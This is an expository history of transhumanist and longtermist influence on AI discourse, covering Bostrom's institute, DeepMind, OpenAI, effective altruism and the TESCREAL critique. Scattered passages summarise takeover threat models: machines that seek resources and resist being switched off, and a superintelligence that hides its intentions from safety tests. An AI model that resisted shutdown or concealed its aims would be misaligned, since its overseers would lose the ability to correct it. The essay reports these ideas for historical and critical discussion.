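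Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August, and Thiel invited the speakers to a party at his house. By Hassabis's account, he knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight instead of asking for money. Thiel invited the founders back to present their plans, and his venture capital firm became DeepMind's first major investor. Tallinn invested too. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

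There is good evidence that Legg belonged to the movement, but the evidence for Hassabis is weak. Hassabis presented his work in January 2011 at a conference of Bostrom's institute, where participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, but giving a talk there doesn't make him a member. The financial link is clear, because the founders met Thiel through the Summit. They might have found another investor, though in 2010 few people would have backed a company that had no product and wanted to build general AI.

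Intellectual influence is harder to establish. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", so he shared the concern and was discussing it with the same people. But DeepMind's early successes, such as programs that learned to play Atari games, combined neural networks with reinforcement learning. Those methods came from computer science and psychology, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had contributed to them.

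### How effective altruism took up the long-term future

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, began with global poverty. Ord had read the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin your coat to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and looked for the charities that would do the most with it. He found that health programmes in poor countries differed so much in cost-effectiveness that a careless choice could lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit.

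In 2009 Toby Ord met William MacAskill, a graduate student with similar ideas, and they talked for five hours about giving. MacAskill helped him found Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities.

Ord was also working for Bostrom, and the same way of comparing causes could lead to a very different conclusion:

1. Donors should support whatever does the most good for the money.
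2. A person's welfare matters equally wherever that person lives.
3. It also matters equally whenever that person lives.
4. Vastly more people may live in the future than are alive today.
5. So even a small reduction in the risk of extinction may do more good than the best charity for the poor.

Singer's readers already accept that distance in space makes no moral difference, and this argument applies the same principle to time. Its last step also depends on the disputed assumptions behind "Astronomical Waste" about people who might never be born and whether donations can reduce the risk.

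"The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, cites "Astronomical Waste", which is direct evidence of an intellectual debt to Bostrom. But Ough also traces longtermism to the economist John Broome and to Derek Parfit, in whose house Bostrom and Sandberg lodged. Parfit argued in 1984, without relying on transhumanism, that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that left a few survivors. Someone can accept all five steps and still want future people to be much like people today.

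According to Sandberg, the influence went both ways, as effective altruists took up existential risk and his institute learned to choose topics by asking where its work would make the most difference. Large donors strengthened the connection. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was planning to spend heavily on longtermist causes, and staff from Oxford travelled to the Bahamas to meet his team. Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that autumn, and his fraud damaged the reputations of those who had worked with him.

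Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her best evidence is that transhumanists used similar reasoning about charity years earlier. In 2002 the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. The two movements shared this style of argument, and they certainly shared members and money. But "Trojan horse" implies that people hid their purpose. Ord started with Singer and global health, so it is more likely that he changed his priorities because he found the arguments about the future persuasive than that he hid them from the start.

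### The institute's decline and closure

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. As contracts ran out, the institute could not replace the people who left, and much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. The AI governance team became an independent organisation in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules.

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute blamed bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to receive one small grant that the university had already approved. Donors offered money to expand a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, but the university found the grant too complicated to accept. The institute described "increasing administrative headwinds" on its closing page, and Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes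 Bostrom on a "pressure to conform".

Former staff also blame the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and wrote Bostrom a letter criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom says that it set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues did not put enough effort into university politics. These admissions are more persuasive than the complaints because they come from people who had been on the institute's side.

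The faculty's view is mostly missing, and its chair, Chris Timpson, declined to comment to Ough. According to Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of Bostrom's institute, the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. The institute had also come to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. But the faculty did not reject the whole subject, since the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied longtermism but did more conventional academic work, outlasted Bostrom's institute there.

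In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The university said publicly only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and that the institute had made an "important contribution". In an account Oxford has not contradicted, Bostrom says officials told him that the university lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the decision had nothing to do with a racist email he had sent in 1996, which became public in January 2023.

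Bostrom told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia". *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative since 2024. "Macrostrategy" is his word for the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future, which was also the old institute's subject. Sandberg has joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, and Armstrong has co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. Drexler still works on AI strategy. By 2025 Ord and MacAskill were both at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligence and has no formal tie to the university.

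## How the ideas entered public discussion of AI

Few people outside the transhumanist movement and universities read the early papers on superintelligence. Magazines took up the subject in 2000, when Bill Joy, a well-known computer engineer, publicly disagreed with Kurzweil about where technology was heading. The subject attracted much more attention after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. By 2026 companies and governments were using the word "superintelligence" in the names of laboratories and agreements, often with a different meaning from Bostrom's.

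### Kurzweil's forecast and Joy's alarm

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain by about 2020, and that people would merge with their machines by the end of the century. He based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, claimed that the rate of fundamental technological change doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the old rate. The figure works if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end:

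10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

About half of this total comes from the century's last decade. If the doubling stopped after fifty years and the rate then stayed level, the century would bring only about 2,200 years of progress.

Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company he had co-founded. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a hotel bar in 1998, where he heard Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle argue about whether people would become robots. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book, and the passage in it that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose home-made bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching them off would amount to suicide.

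Joy saw some merit in this passage, but his own argument was mainly about things that copy themselves:

1. Engineered organisms, nanobots and robots could all reproduce, whereas a bomb explodes only once.
2. Small groups could make them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require.
3. A single accident or attack could therefore spread out of control.
4. Defences would not be ready in time, or would be about as dangerous as the threat.
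5. So people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy called the last step "relinquishment". He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 treaty that followed. The precedent also supports his critics, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and kept developing such weapons in secret. Joy admitted that technologies with so many commercial uses would be harder for inspectors to check. He also thought a breakthrough to nanotechnological assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, which proved wrong.

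Joy relied on Moravec for his argument about robots. Moravec compared humans competing with robots to the South American marsupials that died out when better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Joy did not consider a machine that would protect an arbitrary goal, so he had no reason to ask how engineers might give it a better one.

### The transhumanists' reply

By July 2000, Joy's essay was "getting a lot of buzz", according to Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership. The Extropians had noticed it in March. One member, M. E. Smith, expected many of them to object because Joy thought the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". Another, Ken Clements, predicted that the essay would be "a watershed event".

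In the press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, More (2000) accused Joy of wanting people to give up their future. In his full reply, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accused Joy of ignoring years of work on these dangers, though he misreported the bar conversation, putting Moravec in Searle's place. More argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up such useful technologies, and that if only responsible people stopped, everyone else would hold the most dangerous knowledge. He also called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity that relinquishment would prolong.

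More conceded that "unfriendly AI" was a real danger and that transhumanists had to keep working on it. He proposed that people absorb machine intelligence into their own bodies and organisations, so that there would be no separate machines to fear. He also wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because mere survival was not enough. Bostrom also wanted humanity to become posthuman, but his Maxipok rule, published two years later, puts avoiding existential disaster first.

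Kurzweil accepted a "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would not build machines that could reproduce in the wild, and any machine that did reproduce would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer. He took comfort from the example of computer viruses, because he thought the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. The comparison is weak because people improve their defences against viruses after each attack, and nobody could do that after an attack that killed everyone. Kurzweil expected people to respond much more strongly to lethal dangers, but even a strong response would fail if it came too late.

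The two men's views were closer than their readers might have thought. According to *Medical Enhancement and Posthumanity* (2008), they wrote a joint editorial in 2005 criticizing the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 flu virus.

### The reception of Superintelligence

In 2003 Bostrom was writing mainly for academics. That year he answered five commentators in the journal *Futures* with *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. At least one of them agreed that people should take seriously the chance of machines outsmarting humans within fifty years, but disputed other parts of his case.

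*Superintelligence* was published in Britain in July 2014 and reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books that August. Reviewers were respectful but often unsure how soon the problem would arise. *The Guardian*'s reviewer recalled that hopes of AI soon overtaking human intelligence had first been disappointed in the 1960s, but thought it unwise to dismiss the possibility.

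Famous readers brought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* more attention than its reviewers did. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 Bill Gates told Reddit users that superintelligence concerned him, and cited Musk. Gates recommended the book two months later.

Bostrom's influence on Stephen Hawking is less clear. In May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* came out, Hawking wrote an article in *The Independent* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. They credited Good with the idea of self-improving machines and did not mention Bostrom, but they listed his institute among the few places that studied the problem. In December, Hawking told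 the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

### Puerto Rico and the United Nations

Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others had founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, Bostrom and Musk together in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction, so researchers could sign it without accepting Bostrom's argument. Thousands of people signed. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute wrote an accompanying list of research priorities, which covered ordinary matters such as checking software for errors but also cited *Superintelligence*.

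Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Ough calls this the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Several grants went to computer scientists at leading universities, which made it easier for others to take up the subject.

In October Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee at an event mostly about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In November *The New Yorker* published "The Doomsday Invention", a long profile of him by Raffi Khatchadourian. The profile described Bostrom's transhumanist past as well as his warnings, but few later public statements mentioned that past.

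### Altman, Musk and OpenAI

Sam Altman's February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* is the clearest written evidence of Bostrom's influence on a future AI executive. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

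Altman also repeated much of its argument. He wrote that a machine would not need to hate people to endanger them, because most goals could make use of resources that people need. Survival would be a useful subgoal for many other goals, and progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical". He recalled from his time in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often met their targets in ways nobody had predicted. He thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster than superintelligence, but that it would probably leave survivors.

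In May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email, later made public in a lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Bostrom had also argued that someone would probably build superintelligence eventually, and had concluded in 2003 that careful people should build it soon. Altman concluded that he should help start a laboratory.

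Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole. The founders did not mention Bostrom in the announcement, but Elektor's *OpenAI*, a magazine report on the plan, used his definition of superintelligence. It explained that a single machine would give enormous power to the one company or country that owned it. OpenAI hoped to avoid this by making AI freely available to everyone.

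Bostrom had doubts about that remedy. In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, he argued that sharing research was mostly beneficial in the near term but could later leave developers so close together that any one that stopped for safety tests might lose the race. OpenAI itself came to share much less of its research.

Musk was probably already worried about AI when he read Bostrom's book, which gave him a detailed argument for that fear. He had invested in DeepMind before reading it, and told an interviewer in June 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI. The evidence that the book shaped Altman's thinking is stronger, though rivalry with Google also helps explain why OpenAI was founded.

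### The warning spreads to AI researchers

In a 1995 textbook written with Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell asked what would happen if AI succeeded. Bostrom had not yet written anything on the subject. Russell later endorsed *Superintelligence*, but in *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behavior, rather than giving them the fixed, philanthropic goal that Bostrom had recommended in 2003.

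An example shows why this might make a machine willing to be switched off. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to the machine's owner. The expected value is −5 if the machine acts and 0 if it does nothing. If it lets her decide, and she allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is half of 10, or 5. The machine therefore gains by leaving her in control. It gains nothing if it is already certain whether the action is good, and it may lose if she often makes mistakes.

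Khatchadourian reported in 2015 that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, also worried about AI, but because he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

In 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that recent language models, and his own work comparing brains with computers, had convinced him that digital minds might be a better form of intelligence. Thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and immediately share them with each other. Bostrom had made the same point about copying, but Hinton, who had known of Bostrom's concerns for at least eight years, changed his mind because of the technology.

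Public statements about AI in those years seldom named Bostrom. One exception was the open letter of March 2023, which called for laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months and listed *Superintelligence* in a footnote with about a dozen other works. In May, Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and many others signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no argument, so people who disagreed about how AI might cause extinction could all sign it.

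Bostrom had argued only that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. In their 2025 bestseller, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because companies cannot choose the goals of the AIs they train. That October, Hinton, Prince Harry, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon were among those who signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

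### From a warning to a brand

Companies were advertising superintelligence while these signatories were trying to stop it. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote about how the world should govern it. In September 2024 Altman suggested that it might arrive "in a few thousand days", a phrase quoted in *The Intelligence Age*, a web page about his essay of that name. Three thousand days from then is December 2032. By June 2025 he was writing that humanity was close to "digital superintelligence" and that it was much less weird than it should be. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) also quotes him as expecting enormous gains from faster scientific progress.

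Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The table compares how some of these people and American legislators have used the word "superintelligence".

| Source | Meaning of "superintelligence" |
|---|---|
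| Bostrom, 2014 | An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest |
| OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" |
| A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, September 2025 | AI that can work independently for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most fields, and could change itself in ways that might escape control |
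| The call for a prohibition, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Suleyman at Microsoft, November 2025 | "Humanist" AI that serves people and may be superhuman only in a particular field, such as medicine |

The organisers of the prohibition used "superintelligence" in nearly the same sense as Bostrom. The senators set a lower standard, which a machine could meet by only matching people in most fields. They also made danger part of the definition, which Bostrom did not do because he thought a superintelligence could be friendly. Suleyman's usage could include a machine that only diagnosed diseases, which Bostrom's definition excludes.

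The word "superintelligence" entered diplomacy in September 2026, when the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China after President Trump met President Xi, as Axios reported. According to Reuters, China said it valued the American use of the term but called the talks an AI dialogue in its own statement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

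A company could adopt all the measures in the accord even if no one had built a machine that met Bostrom's definition. American officials seem to use "super intelligence" for the most advanced AI in general. This makes the agreements useful now, but a government's promise about "super intelligence" may therefore have little to do with the takeover Bostrom described.

### What was left behind

In his 2005 history of transhumanism, Bostrom discussed superintelligence alongside nanotechnology and uploading, and wrote that transhumanism did not depend on any of them. Its agenda was to make enhancement safely available to everyone, using technologies such as memory drugs and genetic engineering. The public statements about AI contain almost none of this agenda. Their signatories ask how people can stay alive and in control, so someone who opposes human enhancement can also sign.

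The idea of existential risk also became narrower. The 2023 statement covers only extinction. Under Bostrom's broader definition, a ban on superintelligence that became permanent could contribute to an existential catastrophe, because humanity might never reach technological maturity. Most people who signed the call for a prohibition presumably did not think of a ban as a risk of this kind.

Some transhumanists thought Bostrom himself had abandoned the spirit of their movement. A contributor to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) called his conception of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist". In a long review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) read him as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers allowed to work on it. Goertzel, who develops AI himself, published the review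 in the movement's own journal.

Human enhancement remained more prominent among technology executives than in the open letters. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to connect brains to computers, and argued that people would need to merge with AI to keep up with it, much as More had argued in his reply to Joy. In a 2025 essay, Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help people become who they aspired to be, but he was describing an assistant that would leave users' bodies and minds unchanged.

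### Older warnings

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Good wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1965. None of them relied on transhumanism to see the danger, and Russell draws on Turing and Wiener in his account of it.

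Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, published a popular book in 1997 arguing that a machine takeover was almost inevitable. It had far less effect than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which suggests that timing mattered. By 2014 neural networks had made rapid progress at recognising images, and Google had just bought DeepMind. Bostrom also offered a more careful argument, and his Oxford post probably made it easier for executives and officials to cite him.

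Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) measured part of this change by analysing thirty years of articles about AI in the *New York Times*. They found that coverage rose sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that fears of losing control had grown in recent years. The rise in coverage began five years before Bostrom's book, so the book can't have started it. The study can't separate Bostrom's effect on those fears from the effects of Musk, Hawking and advances in AI.

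Bostrom's influence is easiest to see in the vocabulary and in the case Altman repeated of a machine that harms people while pursuing some other goal. Wiener had already seen that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose, but he did not explain why machines with almost any purpose might seek the same resources and resist being switched off. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had developed that explanation before 2014, so even here Bostrom was often passing on ideas he had helped refine.

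## The dispute over transhumanism's legacy in AI

Few people deny that transhumanists influenced discussion of advanced AI. The dispute is over whether this influence counts against the ideas. The best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they regard as one bundle. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they did so while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children and what the children inherit.

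### Seven movements and one argument

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The table shows how each movement is connected with transhumanism.

| Movement | Central idea | Connection with transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits | The starting point of the bundle |
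| Extropianism | Technology and free markets should let life expand without limit | More's early version of transhumanism |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, and people should help it turn out well | Yudkowsky and Kurzweil were both transhumanists |
| Cosmism | People should merge with technology and spread through space | Goertzel, a transhumanist, wrote a manifesto for the modern version |
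| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | It grew up around Yudkowsky's essays |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good | It shares members and donors with Bostrom's circle |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | It draws partly on "Astronomical Waste" |

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies are trying to build AGI, although nobody has defined it well enough to test it for safety.
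2. Much of the motive comes from the TESCREAL movements, which expect advanced AI to bring utopia or extinction.
3. These movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and the old eugenicists' racism, sexism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people are still widespread among those building AGI.
4. As a result, companies build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and they use talk of safety to avoid accountability.
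5. Researchers should instead build systems for defined tasks, which they can test properly.

DAIR's web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* describes the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

DeepMind's early ties to the Singularity Summit support their claim about motives. Legg and Goertzel also helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence". But the goal is older than the modern movement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others for the workshop that gave AI its name. Companies today also have a simpler motive, because a machine that could do any office job would be worth an enormous amount of money. Transhumanist beliefs probably mattered most around 2010, when DeepMind was looking for its first investors.

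In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as another root of the bundle. Nikolai Fyodorov, the founder of Cosmism, wanted science to resurrect the dead, a hope he took from Christianity rather than from British eugenicists. Adding Cosmism makes the history more accurate but means that eugenics explains less of it.

The argument about testing doesn't depend on any of this history. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it must carry, but nobody can list everything people might ask a completely general system to do. The 2025 paper on AGI also rejects AGI as the field's main goal, arguing that this goal makes it harder for researchers to justify their aims. Developers can reply that they can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it would help someone make a weapon. Bostrom would consider such tests insufficient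 for a different reason, since he thinks a superintelligence might hide its intentions.

Gebru's own best-known research complicates the claim about harm. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The worst program was wrong about 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. These programs had one narrow task, and their flaws didn't depend on their makers believing in superintelligence. On the other hand, Gebru and Buolamwini could measure the bias because the task was clearly defined, which supports the advice to build systems with clearly defined tasks.

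### Huxley and the Eugenics Society

The word "transhumanism" has a clear connection to eugenics through Julian Huxley, who popularised it in 1957. Huxley was a vice-president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962. In the 1930s he supported a campaign to legalise the voluntary sterilisation of people then called mentally defective. As head of UNESCO in 1946, he accepted that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for years, but wanted the public to learn about the subject so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable". In 1962 he recommended that couples use sperm from donors with outstanding qualities.

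Huxley also attacked Nazi racial theory in *We Europeans* (1935), written with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon. Haldane, another of the movement's forerunners, argued against compulsory sterilisation in a 1938 book. Neither man fits the common picture of a eugenicist as a racist who favoured state-enforced sterilisation, though Huxley did think some people's genes were better than others'.

It is harder to show how much the transhumanists of the 1990s took from Huxley besides a name. The Extropians got their ideas about technology largely from Drexler and their politics from Hayek, neither of whom was trying to breed a better population. But many transhumanists wanted genetic technology to make people healthier and more intelligent, which Huxley had wanted too.

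### Coercion and choice

Transhumanists usually answer that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them poor, disabled or from ethnic minorities. Bostrom condemned such programmes in the FAQ, and the Transhumanist Declaration leaves enhancement to personal choice. Agar, who later opposed radical enhancement, defended a "liberal eugenics" in 2004, in which parents, rather than the state, would decide which traits are good.

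This is a large moral difference, because nobody would lose the right to have children. Gebru and Torres still regard genetic enhancement as a second wave of eugenics. Huxley's example helps their case, since he preferred voluntary measures but ranked people by the supposed quality of their genes. If he counts as a eugenicist, transhumanists could be eugenicists too, even though they reject coercion.

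Disability scholars raise a related objection. Adrienne Asch argued that parents who reject an embryo because of a disability let one trait stand for a whole person. Her argument is hard to accept for Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children before they are five. It is more persuasive for intelligence, because a clinic that scores embryos for IQ ranks embryos that would all become healthy children.

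Parents' free choices can also add up to an outcome that resembles a policy. Sparrow argued in 2011 that if parents ought to choose the child with the best prospects, they should take other people's prejudices into account. In a racist society, they might have a reason to prefer lighter skin. Bostrom could reply that this preference is like the preference for tall children, which he wanted governments to discourage. But if governments discourage some choices, parents are no longer entirely free, and somebody has to decide which choices count as improvements. Embryo selection raises a similar problem even if no parent is prejudiced, because the genetic scores are more accurate for some ancestries than for others.

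### Bostrom's 1996 email

In August 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, joined a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list about offensive ways of speaking. As an example of bluntness he liked, he gave a crude sentence saying that black people are less intelligent than white people, and added that he thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how he thought most people would understand the sentence.

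Torres found the message in the archive more than 26 years later. On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published it himself, with an apology, after learning that someone was searching old posts. He repudiated the email, called it disgusting, and said that he had apologised within a day of sending it and that it did not represent his views "then or now". He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal education, nutrition and health care, and said he would leave experts to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He also denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the term.

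Critics objected that he had clearly apologised for the slur but had not clearly withdrawn the claim about intelligence. The phrase "then or now" is also hard to reconcile with an email in which he said that he believed the sentence. Some effective altruists defended him, arguing that he should not have to profess certainty about a scientific question. But he could have said that a task force of the American Psychological Association had found no direct support in 1996 for a genetic explanation of the gap in average test scores between black and white Americans. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, condemned his words as "reprehensible".

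Oxford also condemned the views in the email and opened an inquiry. According to an extract Bostrom put on his website, the investigators told him in August 2023 they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. The university's full reasoning is not public, so outsiders can't judge how the investigators dealt with the objections.

Gebru and Torres treat the email as evidence that the old eugenicists' attitudes survived. It shows that one of the movement's most important thinkers held a racist belief as a young man and felt able to express it on the list. But showing that such attitudes are widespread among people who build AI would require comparing their views with those of similar people in other fields. The email has no bearing on whether machines could improve themselves quickly. It is more relevant to Bostrom's work on enhancing intelligence, where readers have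 to trust his judgement about which human differences matter.

### The Trojan horse

Gleiberman puts less weight on eugenics than Gebru and Torres do. She argues that talk of safety "inoculated" transhumanism against criticism. By warning that AI might cause extinction, Bostrom and his allies avoided looking like naive optimists, even though they still wanted people to build it. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

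She also finds a tension in this position. Its supporters describe superintelligence as inevitable, which makes a ban look pointless, yet they worry that humanity might never build it. That worry implies that people could also decide not to build it.

Gleiberman's most detailed evidence is about effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), she analysed 4,836 online documents from the movement's organisations, leaders, members and funders. She found that phrases such as "doing good" meant malaria nets to the public and, increasingly, AI safety to committed members. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its recruitment as a funnel meant to move people from general interest towards the core. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group, wrote that the group prioritised the long-term future but that it was "much easier to fundraise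 for poverty charities".

Some of her evidence changes the usual story that the movement began with a focus on poverty and became concerned with the future later. Ord has written that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003, four years before Ord first launched Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped make its first logo. Pablo Stafforini, who became MacAskill's research assistant, had founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003.

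But much of this was public. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new members often start with poverty or animal suffering and are then persuaded by the arguments about existential risk. Singer described those arguments in the last chapter of his 2015 book on effective altruism. MacAskill also says that an organisation he co-founded has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for causes such as malaria nets, which would be a lot of money to raise for causes that were only a disguise. Gleiberman herself has "no doubt" that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. A donor who heard only about malaria could still reasonably feel misled about what the leaders cared about most.

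The documents give less evidence of why people changed their minds. Gleiberman interviewed nobody because she expected guarded answers, and it's impossible to tell from public posts whether someone was manipulated or heard a good argument.

The theory of inoculation is also hard to test, because under it a warning about AI counts as advertising for AI. Yudkowsky is a difficult case for her, since someone who secretly wanted to speed up AI would be unlikely to spend years asking governments to stop it. Her point about consequences is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, partly in the hope of making AI safer, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT later set off a race to build larger models.

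Gleiberman also lists grants of nearly $3 million to a laboratory that maps brains and more than $8 million for research on ageing. These projects are closer to the older transhumanist programme, though many scientists study ageing without ever having heard of transhumanism.

### A bundle of people who disagree

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the acronym identifies some shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligent life from Earth should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

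Brennan objects that Torres infers a single ideology from these shared assumptions. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Many disagreements are also about facts. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, and Brennan points out that a longtermist who took even this risk seriously might want to ban aeroplanes for a while. Longtermists don't campaign for that because they think AI is more dangerous, and Torres disagrees with them about the danger.

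Brennan spends much of the essay on Torres's hostility to economic growth and never discusses eugenics. Even if Torres is wrong about growth, their account of where transhumanism came from could easily be right.

Globaia, in a simplified guide to "The TESCREAL Bundle", adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. This makes the claim fairer, because it then concerns what drives the race to build AGI rather than every engineer. But Gebru and Torres still need to explain how the eugenicists' attitudes reach systems built by engineers who may never have heard of the movements.

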